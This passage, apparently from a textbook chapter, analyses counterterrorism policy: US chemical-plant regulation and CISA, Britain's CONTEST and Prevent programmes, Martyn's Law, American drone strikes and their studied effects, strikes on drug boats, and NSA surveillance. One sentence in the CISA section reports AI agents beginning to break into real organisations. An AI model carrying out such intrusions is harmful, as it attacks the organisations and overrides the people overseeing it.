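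A chemical company hardens its plant too little because most of the people its fence protects are not its shareholders. This is the opposite of one result from Arce and Sandler's game, in which countries harden too much.

Losses from an accident can spread as far as losses from an attack. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small gas pumping station in Michigan threatened the whole distribution network. The governor asked residents to turn down their heating, and carmakers stopped production.

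Congress relied on voluntary cooperation in most sectors, but in 2006 it authorised DHS to regulate chemical plants, because terrorists could steal explosive ingredients or release toxic gas over a city. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, plants with more than a set quantity of certain chemicals had to report them. DHS sorted the riskiest plants into four tiers, approved their security plans and sent inspectors. Plants that got rid of the chemicals were no longer covered, and officials told Congress that more than 3,000 had removed, reduced or changed their stocks. Removing the chemicals ends the risk, as removing uranium from a research reactor does. But the law exempted water treatment works, many of which store chlorine.

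The law was temporary, and Congress had to keep renewing it. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. The government can now advise plants but cannot require them to follow the advice, and the administration proposed phasing out the remaining inspectors in its 2026 budget. Nobody has shown that the rules prevented an attack or that the lapse has led to one, and attacks on chemical plants are so rare that their absence is little evidence either way.

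### From terrorism to all hazards and cyberattacks

Just after the attacks of September 2001, 46 per cent of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem. By late 2005 the figure had fallen to between 6 and 8 per cent, and Hurricane Katrina had broken the levees protecting New Orleans. In 2006 a task force advising DHS called the defence of individual assets "brittle", because the government could not protect every target and attackers would find ways around the defences.

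President Barack Obama replaced Bush's directive in 2013 with one that covered all hazards, including terrorism, storms, accidents and cyberattacks. It emphasised resilience over guarding individual sites. For example, building a second pipeline makes the first less critical, whatever might destroy it.

Lists of critical assets can leave out the systems those assets depend on. Water officials told GAO that the national list was no use before a hurricane in 2017, because it could include a major hospital but not the water system without which the hospital would have to evacuate. Lists also work poorly against cyberattacks, because one software flaw can expose hundreds of companies that are each too small to be listed. In 2021 a cyberattack on a single company, Colonial Pipeline, disrupted fuel supplies across much of the south-eastern United States. Of the 25 officials and industry representatives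 GAO interviewed for its 2022 report, 20 named cyberattacks among the most common threats they faced.

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) inside the Department of Homeland Security in 2018 to lead the protection of critical infrastructure. In 2019 CISA published a list of 55 "national critical functions", such as supplying water, to help it trace how a failure in one system spreads to others. Most of the people the Government Accountability Office asked about the functions were not involved with them, did not know about them or were unsure what they were for. In 2022 Congress again went beyond voluntary cooperation and ordered CISA to make infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but was still collecting comments on it in February 2026.

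### CISA and the states in 2025 and 2026

By then CISA had lost many of its staff. Press reports in spring 2025 predicted that departures could reach a third of the workforce. At the same time, AI agents were beginning to break into real organisations. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said CISA needed to get "back on mission". In September 2025 state cybersecurity officials told reporters that they were getting less help from CISA.

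On 13 March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal arrangement that had let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in private since 2006. Some observers feared that companies would share less information, while others hoped for a better arrangement. In early 2026 the department was reportedly finalising a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience. Days after the original arrangement ended, President Trump ordered that state and local governments take more responsibility for preparedness. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service, the policies needed to carry out that order were still not available.

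State officials know their sites better than federal officials do, and several told GAO that the national list included assets that were not critical to their states. But a state that pays to protect a pipeline shares the benefit with every other state the pipeline supplies, so it has the same reason as a private owner to spend too little. Some states had also told GAO that they lacked the expertise to work out what would happen if a complex system failed.

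## The United Kingdom's CONTEST strategy

Since 2003 the British government has organised its counterterrorism work around threat, vulnerability and impact, three quantities much like those in the American risk formula. Sir David Omand, the Cabinet Office's security and intelligence coordinator, led the drafting of the strategy, called CONTEST, in response to the September 11 attacks. The government published it only in 2006, a year after four suicide bombers had killed 52 people on London's transport system. It published later editions in 2009, 2011, 2018 and 2023, all with the same four strands.

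| Strand | Aim | What it lowers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue | Stop attacks | Threat | Surveillance, arrests, prosecutions |
| Prevent | Stop people becoming terrorists or supporting them | Threat | Referrals from schools, mentoring |
| Protect | Harden targets | Vulnerability | Airport screening, vehicle barriers |
| Prepare | Limit the damage | Impact | Emergency-service exercises |

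Pursue is preemption, Protect is target hardening and Prepare is mostly resilience. Prevent doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. In terms of the terror-stock model that Kaplan and his co-authors applied to Israel, Pursue removes attackers from the stock, while Prevent tries to reduce the number who join it.

The government spends about £3 billion a year on counterterrorism but does not regularly publish how much goes to each strand, and the same police officers often work on several. Prevent's central budget, however, was £23.4 million in 2025–26, or 0.8 per cent of the total, and officials left 28 per cent of it unspent, according to the National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high*. The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism* gives a higher figure of £38.7 million, or 1.3 per cent. By comparison,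 the government is spending £58 million this year on police patrols and security for Jewish communities, according to the Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026).

### The liquid-bomb plot of 2006

MI5, the domestic security service, already suspected Abdulla Ahmed Ali, a Londoner, when he flew home from Pakistan in June 2006. Officers secretly searched his luggage and found a powdered soft drink and a large number of batteries. They followed him and his associates for weeks, and hid a camera and microphone in an east London flat where the men were turning drinks bottles into bombs. Ali was also looking up flights from Heathrow to North America.

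The police wanted to wait for more evidence. On 9 August they heard that Pakistan had arrested Rashid Rauf, the plotters' contact there, and they arrested the main suspects that night in case the news alerted them. The men had not yet finished a bomb or bought tickets, which made the case harder to prove. In 2008 a jury convicted three of them of conspiracy to murder but could not agree on whether they had meant to attack aircraft. In 2009 a second jury, which also saw their coded emails to Pakistan, convicted them of plotting to attack aircraft.

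By the next morning British airports had banned liquids and most hand luggage from aircraft cabins. The limit of 100 millilitres per container followed in November. Surveillance had already stopped this plot, so the new rule was useful only against others who might copy it. It has inconvenienced passengers all over the world. Edinburgh and Birmingham airports began to allow two-litre containers in July 2025, after installing scanners that examine liquids inside bags.

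### Detention without charge and control orders

Police who arrest early often need time to find evidence afterwards. Prime Minister Tony Blair made this argument after the London bombings of July 2005, when he proposed letting police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, up from 14. On 9 November 2005 the House of Commons rejected the proposal by 322 votes to 291, then accepted 28 days. His successor, Gordon Brown, tried for 42 days in 2008 and gave up after the House of Lords voted it down. The limit returned to 14 days in January 2011. While it was 28, police held only eleven people for more than 14 days and released three of them without charge, which does little to support the claim that they needed 90.

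Detention before charge did not help with suspects whom the government could neither prosecute nor deport. A 2001 law let it hold foreigners in this position indefinitely, but in December 2004 the country's highest court ruled that this breached human rights law, partly because British suspects who were just as dangerous stayed free. In 2005 Parliament replaced the power with *control orders*, which also applied to British citizens. The Home Secretary could make a suspect wear an electronic tag, stay at home for up to 16 hours a day, give up his phone and move to another town. Much of the evidence was secret. A security-cleared lawyer argued the suspect's side but could not discuss this evidence with him. In 2009 the same court ruled that the government must tell suspects enough of the case against them for them to answer it.

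Of the 52 people under control orders, seven absconded. In 2011 the coalition government introduced a milder version, Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures, which lasted at most two years and did not allow forced relocation. Two more men then absconded. Parliament restored forced relocation in 2015 and raised the limit to five years in 2021. Nobody has shown how many attacks either kind of order stopped. The orders punished people whom no court had convicted, but they were much cheaper than following a suspect around the clock.

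### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi blew himself up in a foyer of the Manchester Arena as a concert ended, killing 22 people. A retired judge, Sir John Saunders, led a public inquiry that reported in three volumes between 2021 and 2023. He found failures in intelligence, in security at the venue and in the emergency response.

MI5 had closed its file on Abedi in 2014. In the months before the attack it received two pieces of intelligence about him, and its officers judged at the time that neither concerned terrorism. One officer thought that one of them might matter to national security, but did not discuss it with colleagues at once or write it up the same day. Saunders concluded that faster action could have led officers to follow Abedi when he flew back from Libya four days before the attack and to find the car where he kept his explosives. He considered it a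 realistic possibility, but did not find it probable, that MI5 would then have learned enough to prevent the bombing.

At the arena, Abedi waited with a large rucksack in a part of the foyer the cameras did not cover. A member of the public challenged him and reported him to a steward about 15 minutes before the explosion. The steward eventually told a colleague, who tried to radio the control room but could not get through. The colleague also worried that people would call him a racist if he was wrong. No police officer was in the foyer, and two of the officers on duty had taken a meal break of more than two hours. Saunders blamed the venue's operator, its security contractor and the British Transport Police. He thought Abedi would probably still have detonated the bomb if someone had confronted him, but would have killed fewer people.

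Only one paramedic reached the foyer in the first 40 minutes, and firefighters took more than two hours to arrive. Saunders found that one victim, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with better care.

### Martyn's Law

Figen Murray, whose son Martyn Hett died in the Manchester Arena bombing, campaigned for a law requiring venues to prepare for attacks. Parliament passed the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act in April 2025. A venue's duties under the Act depend on how many people its operator can reasonably expect to be there at one time.

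| | 200 to 799 people | 800 people or more |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Register with the regulator. Have procedures for evacuating people, bringing them inside, locking the doors and warning them | The same, plus measures such as bag searches or cameras, a written plan and a named senior manager |
| Premises covered | About 155,000 | About 24,000 |
| Average cost per year | About £330 | About £5,000 |
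| Largest fixed penalty | £10,000 | £18 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue |

Public events that draw 800 or more people and check tickets or passes are also in the upper tier, while most schools and places of worship are in the lower tier whatever their size. Operators only have to do what is "reasonably practicable". The lower tier requires no building work, and its procedures are closer to resilience than to hardening.

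At these averages, the total cost is about £170 million a year. Mueller and Stewart put the loss from the Boston Marathon bombing at $500 million, or roughly £380 million. If the law halved the loss from such an attack, it would break even at about one attack a year. Cheap procedures for smaller venues account for less than a third of the cost. Like the owners of American chemical plants, venue operators have too little reason to pay for these measures voluntarily.

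The government promised venues at least two years to prepare, so the duties cannot begin before April 2027. On 30 September 2026, Security Minister Dan Jarvis said the government had published guidance for venues and was moving towards bringing the law into force (*Security Minister's speech at the International Security Expo*, 2026). The law does not cover open streets or small gatherings such as the children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, that a 17-year-old attacked in 2024.

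### How a Prevent referral works

The Southport attacker's school had reported him to Prevent three times. Since 2015 schools, hospitals, councils, prisons and other public bodies have had a legal duty to help keep people from being drawn into terrorism. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) explains how reports are made and handled. A teacher who thinks a pupil is at risk, for example, sends a form to the police. Specialist officers assess the case and either close it, sometimes suggesting another service, or pass it to a *Channel* panel, which the local council chairs. The panel can offer mentoring, theological guidance or help with education and careers. Taking part is voluntary, and a parent must agree for anyone under 18.

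Police screen out most Prevent referrals. In the year to September 2025 they received a record 10,293 and judged 78 per cent ineligible for Channel, leaving about 2,260. The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026) says that from 2015 to March 2025 police assessed more than 66,000 referrals, panels considered over 12,850 cases, and some 5,700 people accepted support. About one person accepted support for every twelve referrals.

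The share of referrals involving a clear, dominant extremist ideology fell from 73 per cent in 2017 to 30 per cent in the latest figures. Channel accepted only 7 per cent of referrals with no identified ideology, according to ASIS International.

### Why three referrals did not stop the Southport attack

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana killed three girls at the dance class, Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar, and injured eight other children and two adults. His school had first referred him in December 2019, when he was 13, after he used its computers to read about school shootings. It referred him again in February 2021 because of his social media posts about Qaddafi, and in April 2021 after a teacher saw him reading about a terrorist attack on London Bridge.

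Officers never sent Rudakubana's case to a Channel panel. They were looking for signs that he was susceptible to a terrorist ideology, and decided each time that he was not. *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* notes that the same thing had happened with the man who committed the Plymouth murders of 2021. A later review found that Prevent had closed Rudakubana's case too early and had enough evidence to take it further, according to Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels*. Three referrals in 16 months were themselves evidence of risk, even if none pointed to a cause he supported.

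Sir Adrian Fulford's public inquiry, which reported in April 2026, put most weight on what happened after the police closed the file. No agency took responsibility for the danger the attacker posed, and schools, police, social workers and health services kept passing him on. The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) lists four other basic failings: poor information sharing, professionals who used his autism to excuse his behaviour, neglect of his online activity, and parents who did not call the police.

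Prevent can fail even when a person's ideology is clear. Lord Anderson's *Lessons for Prevent* (2025) also examined the case of Ali Harbi Ali, an Islamist whom Channel accepted but soon discharged, years before he murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021.

The Home Office announced in February 2026 that a referral does not require an identifiable ideology, and a senior officer must now approve the closure of any repeat referral. The Home Office is also bringing in a law against planning a mass killing, whatever the motive, which would let police arrest someone like Rudakubana before an attack. But the Home Office and the counterterrorism police still disagree about when a person fascinated by violence should qualify for Channel. There were 818 referrals of such people in the year to September 2025. Even if one in a hundred of them would go on to attack somebody, panels would have to deal with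 99 others for each attacker, and the real share is probably much lower.

### Suspicion of Muslims and children, and the opposite complaint

Prevent's critics have long argued that it treats Muslims as suspects. In 2007 its first grants went to councils with large Muslim populations. Three years later, people in two largely Muslim parts of Birmingham discovered that police had used counterterrorism money to put up about 200 cameras, a third of them hidden. The police removed them without switching them on. According to LBC, Asian people made up 18 per cent of referrals with a recorded ethnicity in the latest figures, twice their share of the population. But officials recorded ethnicity in only about half of cases, and it is a rough guide to religion.

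More than half of the people referred to Prevent in the year to March 2025 were children. Officers closed 79 per cent of the 4,715 referrals of children without further action, according to the Children's Commissioner for England. The Open Rights Group's *Rising Prevent referrals and the runaway train of mass surveillance* objects that the following September's figures included almost 400 children under ten. In 2016 staff at a nursery in Luton suggested referring a four-year-old who had drawn his father cutting a cucumber, because they misheard "cucumber" as "cooker bomb". A closed referral leaves no criminal record, but the police keep the data, and the family may well become less willing to confide in a school.

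Sir William Shawcross reached the opposite conclusion in the government's independent review of Prevent, published in February 2023. He wrote that Prevent had a "culture of timidity" and neglected Islamists for fear of offending Muslims. Islamist cases made up 80 per cent of live counterterrorism police investigations but only 22 per cent of referrals to Prevent. BBC News' *Prevent counter-terror scheme lambasted in review* reports that he also thought Prevent did too little against non-violent Islamist extremism. Amnesty International and many Muslim groups had boycotted the review because of Shawcross's earlier remarks about Islam.

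The gap Shawcross pointed to has since widened. Islamist cases fell to 8 per cent of referrals in the year to September 2025, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. This does not prove that the programme is timid about Islamism, because police investigate people suspected of crimes, while teachers refer troubled teenagers, and the growth in referrals has come mostly from teenagers with no ideology. Nor does it refute the complaint about the programme's treatment of Muslims, since a programme can overlook dangerous Islamists and still alarm thousands of harmless families.

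In November 2025 an independent commission under Sir Declan Morgan, a former chief justice of Northern Ireland, proposed moving Prevent's work into ordinary council safeguarding. That would reduce the stigma, but Fulford's findings suggest that the move would work only if one agency were clearly responsible for each dangerous person.

### What officials have and have not measured

Ministers usually judge Pursue by counting plots. When Home Secretary Suella Braverman launched the 2023 edition of CONTEST, she reported nine attacks and 39 disrupted plots since 2018, according to Professional Security's *Braverman launches Contest 2023* (2023). Police therefore stopped 81 per cent of known attacks, but the figure depends on what they count as a plot and has the same weakness as the FBI's arrest totals.

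Prevent has had closer scrutiny. *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found evidence that Prevent's Channel programme helps the people it supports. In 2024–25, 58 per cent left with no remaining terrorism concerns, and repeat referrals fell from 34 to 21 per cent over a decade. Neither figure has a comparison group, so some of these people might have lost interest in extremism without any help. The office said it could not reach its usual verdict on value for money because an effect on terrorism was too hard to prove.

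They also criticised the Home Office for doing too little to evaluate Channel, despite its promise of a full evaluation after Shawcross's review. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reached a similar conclusion in its October 2026 report *Safeguarding arrangements for people at risk of radicalisation have not kept pace* and asked the counterterrorism police for data good enough to determine what works.

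At £23.4 million a year, Prevent would break even if it stopped one attack as costly as the Boston bombing every 16 years. This estimate leaves out what councils, schools and police spend on Prevent, which the Home Office does not know, and any harm to people wrongly suspected under it.

No official evaluation has compared CONTEST's four strands to find where extra spending would prevent the most harm. The July 2023 edition of the strategy appears to be the latest, although the government has since rewritten much of Prevent's guidance. It also raised the national threat level to "severe" in April 2026 after a stabbing in Golders Green, a Jewish area of London. Fulford's next report, on people fixated on violence, is due in spring 2027.

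## American drone strikes against al-Qaeda and its successors

British police could arrest the liquid-bomb plotters in London, but the men's contact, Rashid Rauf, was in Pakistan. He escaped from custody there in December 2007 and reportedly died in an American drone strike eleven months later. Drones, which are aircraft with no pilot on board that can watch a place for many hours and fire missiles at it, became the main American means of preemption where nobody could, or would, make arrests.

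### The campaign and its death toll

The CIA carried out the first drone strike far from a battlefield on 3 November 2002, in Yemen. It killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, a suspect in the bombing of the USS *Cole*, and five other people in his car. In June 2004 the CIA began strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas, where al-Qaeda's leaders had taken refuge after the American invasion of Afghanistan. Strikes there were rare until 2008. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, report 122 strikes in 2010, the peak year, and 48 in 2012. The last strike in Pakistan came in 2018. The campaigns in Yemen and Somalia peaked later. The American military reported more than 120 strikes in Yemen in 2017 and 63 in Somalia in 2019.

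A *personality strike* targets a named person. In a *signature strike*, the CIA does not know who the people are and targets them for their behaviour, such as training with weapons or gathering at a compound that militants use. Signature strikes became common in 2008 and caused some of the worst mistakes. On 17 March 2011 missiles killed about 40 people in North Waziristan, many of them elders who were settling a dispute over a mine. In January 2015 a strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, whom hundreds of hours of surveillance had not detected.

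The highest estimates of civilian deaths are several times the lowest. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, and New America, a Washington think tank, both based their counts mainly on press reports.

| Source | Strikes covered | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 473 outside war zones, 2009–2015 | 64 to 116 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Outside war zones, 2009–2015 | 380 to 801 |
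| New America | 414 in Pakistan, 2004–2018 | 245 to 303 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 430 in Pakistan, 2004–2018 | 424 to 969 |

A leaked Pakistani government report listed at least 147 civilians among 746 people killed between 2006 and 2009, or about one in five, according to Oxford Research Group's *US Drone Strikes in Pakistan Ineffective and Illegitimate*. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2020) gives reasons to distrust every side's casualty figures. American officials tended to assume that any man of military age was a militant, militants sealed off strike sites, and Pakistani newspapers often printed high figures without evidence.

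### What "imminent" came to mean

The United States justified strikes outside war zones partly as self-defence against imminent attack. The case of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher in al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, tested that argument because the government wanted to kill a citizen without a trial. A Justice Department paper, leaked in 2013, concluded that an "imminent" threat did not require "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place in the immediate future. It argued that al-Qaeda's leaders were always planning attacks and the government might get only one chance to stop them. A drone killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. Two weeks later another strike killed his 16-year-old son, also an American citizen, whom officials said they had not targeted.

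On this reading, "imminent" describes a person's job rather than the timing of an attack. That resembles the Bush administration's case for acting against Iraq despite uncertainty about time and place, though a missile aimed at one man does far less harm than an invasion if the intelligence is wrong. The one-chance argument is reasonable for a known organiser of attacks whom nobody can arrest. It is much weaker for a signature strike, where the government does not know whom it is killing. No court reviewed the evidence in advance, and a federal judge had dismissed a lawsuit by al-Awlaki's father in 2010.

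In May 2013 President Obama limited strikes outside war zones to people who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" and could not feasibly be captured. The rules also required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt, a standard that *Double Standards* (2021) examines. Civilian deaths in Pakistan had already fallen steeply by 2012, so the 2013 rules cannot explain most of the decline.

### Did the strikes reduce attacks?

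Johnston and Sarbahi divided Pakistan's tribal areas into their seven districts, called agencies, and counted strikes and militant attacks in each one every week from January 2007 to September 2011. Their basic equation is

attacks(i,t) = a(i) + b × strikes(i,t) + h(t) + e(i,t),

where i is the agency and t the week. The term a(i) absorbs lasting differences between agencies, h(t) absorbs whatever affected all of them in the same week, and e(i,t) is the error. The effect of one more strike is b. An agency had 0.88 attacks in an average week, and the estimate implies about 0.68 with a strike, a fall of 23 per cent. Strikes that killed a leader were associated with a larger fall. Attacks did not rise in surrounding areas up to 150 kilometres away, so Johnston and Sarbahi found no transference.

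They treat the week of a strike as close to random because it depends on clouds, how many drones are free and even lawyers' working hours. But clear skies may also keep militants indoors, which would reduce attacks even without a strike. Weekly counts also include attacks from earlier in the same week as the strike. They found no reliable effect after the first week and had no data on recruitment. The US Air Force's research office partly funded the work.

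Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, studied a longer period, comparing parts of the tribal areas where Pakistan let American drones fly with parts where it did not. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks a month, in an area where there had been about 21 a month the year before. The damage from the strikes alone could not account for a fall that large. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear, which made militants travel less, avoid telephones and suspect one another of spying.

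Mir (2018), in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, examines why American drone strikes in Pakistan worked so much better after 2008. Between 2004 and 2007, al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban, an alliance of local militants, gained bases and recruits despite occasional strikes. The United States then learned far more about the population the militants were hiding in, through intercepted calls, constant aerial surveillance and Pakistani intelligence, and got better at acting on leads before they went stale. Both groups lost bases and suffered desertions until at least 2014, though Pakistani ground offensives also account for some of their losses. In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir adds that American forces in Yemen lacked sustained surveillance and a capable local partner until 2013.

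Rigterink compared strikes that killed a terrorist leader with strikes that targeted one and missed, much as Jaeger and Paserman did for Israel. She read accounts of 443 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. To avoid counting people whom officials labelled leaders only after their deaths, she kept only targets whom an independent Stanford University project recognised as leaders. That left 15 hits and 30 misses. In three of the six months after a hit, the group carried out between 48 and 70 per cent more attacks than after a miss. Attacks on civilians and unclaimed attacks also rose, and groups split more often. Rigterink concludes that new leaders struggled to control their men, who wanted more violence than the old leaders had allowed.

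Her result depends on which groups she counts as al-Qaeda. She includes its branches abroad, which carried out about 1,800 of the 1,849 attacks attributed to al-Qaeda in her data, mostly in Iraq and Yemen. If she counts only the core group and its South Asian branch, the effect disappears. Including the other branches is defensible because al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan tried to restrain them, but there were many other reasons for the wars in Iraq and Yemen to worsen.

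Mahmood and Jetter (2019) also found that strikes did harm, without relying on cases involving leaders. They used wind, which affects when drones can operate, to separate the effect of strikes from the reasons for ordering them, and estimated that strikes caused 16 per cent of terrorist attacks in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016. Using wind is better than comparing dates only if wind does not itself affect the militants' plans.

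These findings can partly be reconciled. Johnston and Sarbahi measure attacks in one district during one week, while Rigterink measures a whole organisation's attacks across the world for six months. A strike could reduce attacks in the district that week and still lead the organisation to carry out more attacks overall. Rigterink also compares hits with near misses, so her method cannot detect a fall in attacks caused by the fear that Mir and Moore describe, because a near miss frightens a group too. The presence of drones may therefore have suppressed violence in the tribal areas, while killing senior leaders added little or made matters worse. Mahmood and Jetter's result is harder to reconcile with the others, because they count attacks across the whole country and find that strikes increased them.

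### Whether strikes created recruits

In 2018 the political scientist Aqil Shah examined whether drone strikes caused a backlash that helped militants recruit. He interviewed well over 100 people from North Waziristan, the most heavily bombed agency, and studied opinion surveys and the trial testimony of terrorists convicted in the United States. He found little or no evidence that strikes drove recruitment, locally or nationally. People more often attributed it to the Pakistani army's violence, economic grievances and militants who forced young men to join. Mir's interviews with surviving militants support this finding, since the militants remembered shortages of men and a fear that any volunteer might be a spy.

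Neither man could interview a random sample, and people in a militant stronghold have reason to be careful about what they tell a stranger. Strikes also angered people far from where they hit, such as Faisal Shahzad, who cited them as a motive for leaving a car bomb in Times Square in 2010. A study of recruitment in Waziristan would miss a handful of such people, but one competent bomber among them could have killed more Americans than any attack since 2001.

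### Al-Qaeda's letters and its branches

American special forces killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, on 2 May 2011 and took his computers and letters, which a missile would probably have destroyed. The letters support the argument that drones put al-Qaeda under severe pressure. In 2010 bin Laden advised members to move to Kunar, an Afghan province where mountains and trees would hide them, and told operatives not to leave their safe houses on clear days. The scholar Nelly Lahoud, who read thousands of pages of the papers, argues that the 2001 invasion had already broken al-Qaeda's ability to attack abroad. If she is right, the drones kept down a group that was already weak. Mir's account, in which al-Qaeda recovered between 2004 and 2007, implies that the drones achieved more.

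Al-Qaeda's core group has not carried out another attack on the scale of 2001, but its branches survived and spread. The Yemeni branch equipped the Christmas Day bomber in 2009, the Somali group al-Shabaab still controls territory, and another branch has grown across Mali and Burkina Faso. The Islamic State broke away in 2014 and held cities in Iraq and Syria until 2017. Local ground troops with American air support took the last of its territory in 2019. The Islamic State's Afghan branch was blamed for killing more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow in 2024. The Pakistan Taliban recovered after the Afghan Taliban returned to power in 2021.

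Most of these groups grew where a government had collapsed or lost control, and drone strikes could not restore that control. Their spread is good evidence that disrupting the leaders did not end the movement, but the strikes may still have disrupted the people they targeted. The absence of another large attack on the United States is also hard to credit to drones, since cockpit doors, watchlists and the FBI's task forces were in use at the same time.

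### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, an Islamic State suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Three days later the military was looking for a white Toyota Corolla that it believed would carry another bomb. Drones followed such a car for about eight hours. The driver stopped at a building that analysts had linked to the Islamic State, and he and other men loaded heavy containers. When he reached a house near the airport, officers ordered a strike.

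The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous". After the *New York Times* traced Ahmadi's movements and interviewed his colleagues, the Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September.

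Some invented figures show how the clues could mislead. Suppose Kabul had 5,000 white Corollas, one of which carried a bomb. Suppose that one innocent car in 100 stopped at a suspect building that day, that one in 20 carried heavy containers, and that the bomber's car had a 90 per cent chance of doing each. The expected numbers of cars that fit both clues are

innocent cars: 4,999 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 2.5

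bomber's car: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The chance that a matching car is the bomber's is 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 2.5), or about 24 per cent. It is this low, even though each clue seems strong, because there were thousands of innocent cars. Analysts who had already settled on one car also interpreted each new stop as confirmation. An Air Force inspector general found both this kind of bias and poor communication, and said that video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. He found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

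Eleven months after the strike that killed Ahmadi, the CIA killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, on a balcony in Kabul, with no reported civilian deaths. It had identified him and studied his habits for months. In the earlier strike, the military faced a real deadline, had only hours, and did not know Ahmadi's name. Reporters could reach Ahmadi's house, but if he had died in a remote valley in Waziristan, the official count might still list him as a terrorist.

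### Wider permission to strike, 2025–2026

President Biden's 2022 rules generally required his approval for strikes outside conventional war zones. In early 2025 the Trump administration dropped that requirement and let commanders choose from a wider range of targets. American forces then carried out more than 100 strikes in Somalia that year, well above the previous peak in 2019.

The administration also used counterterrorism methods against drug smugglers. In February 2025 it put Latin American cartels and gangs on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, which lets the government freeze assets and prosecute supporters but does not authorise killing. On 2 September 2025 the military nevertheless destroyed a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people, two of whom survived the first strike and died in a second. *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* (Bertrand,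 2026) reports that a classified legal opinion treats members of at least two dozen cartels and suspected trafficking groups on a secret list as enemy combatants.

The campaign had killed at least 240 people in more than 70 strikes by late October 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*. A strike on 30 November killed six more (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). The military says intelligence tied each boat to smuggling but has published little evidence. Reporters who spoke to relatives found that the dead included fishermen, labourers, petty criminals and at least one local crime boss, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Military Kills Six More Drug Smuggling Suspects in Two Boat Strikes* (2025).

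President Trump says the country is in an "armed conflict" with the cartels and that the strikes save Americans from overdoses. Congress has not authorised such a conflict, and Democrats in Congress have failed to restrict the strikes. Al-Qaeda had killed thousands of Americans and meant to kill more, whereas smugglers want to sell drugs. Even the loose version of imminence in the 2011 paper required a leader who was planning violent attacks. The government also weakened its case by sending two survivors of an October 2025 strike home to Colombia and Ecuador, when it could have detained or prosecuted them if it had evidence that they were dangerous.

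The main justification for drone strikes in Waziristan, that the targets were beyond the reach of arrest, never applied to the boats. The Coast Guard still stops smugglers' boats in the eastern Pacific without killing the crews, so it can seize the drugs, collect evidence and question people. Most fentanyl, the drug behind many fatal overdoses, comes overland from Mexico. Smugglers who find the sea routes too dangerous can hide cocaine in shipping containers, a form of transference that the networks have used before.

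Outside review remains limited. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of whether the strikes followed the military's targeting procedures, but it will not consider whether the strikes are legal. In September Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to seek the approval of allies in the region, but said the military would "still blow up ships if need be".

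## Bulk surveillance and coercive interrogation: what official reviews found

The United States had to find people before it could kill them with drones. To find them, the government collected phone records and messages on a scale the public learned about only in 2013, and the CIA used violence to make prisoners talk. Officials credited both methods with stopping attacks, and reviewers with access to secret files later checked those claims.

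### The two programmes exposed in 2013

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published the first of many articles based on documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The articles revealed two programmes.

Under the first program, phone companies gave the NSA daily records of nearly all their customers' calls, including calls within the United States. The records listed the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what people said. President Bush began this collection on his own authority in October 2001. From May 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side, renewed it about every 90 days.

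The second programme collects the content of messages. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government make American companies hand over the emails and calls of foreigners it believes are abroad. The court approves the general rules once a year, but no judge approves each target. This is technically targeted rather than bulk collection, because it starts from particular people's addresses and numbers, but the intelligence agencies counted about 89,000 targets in 2013 and 246,000 in 2022. When a target writes to an American, the NSA also collects the American's side of the exchange.

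### How far contact chaining reaches

NSA analysts searched the phone records by *contact chaining*. They began with a "seed", a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist group. Software then found every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop) and their contacts in turn (the third). If each number has k new contacts, three hops reach

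k + k² + k³ numbers.

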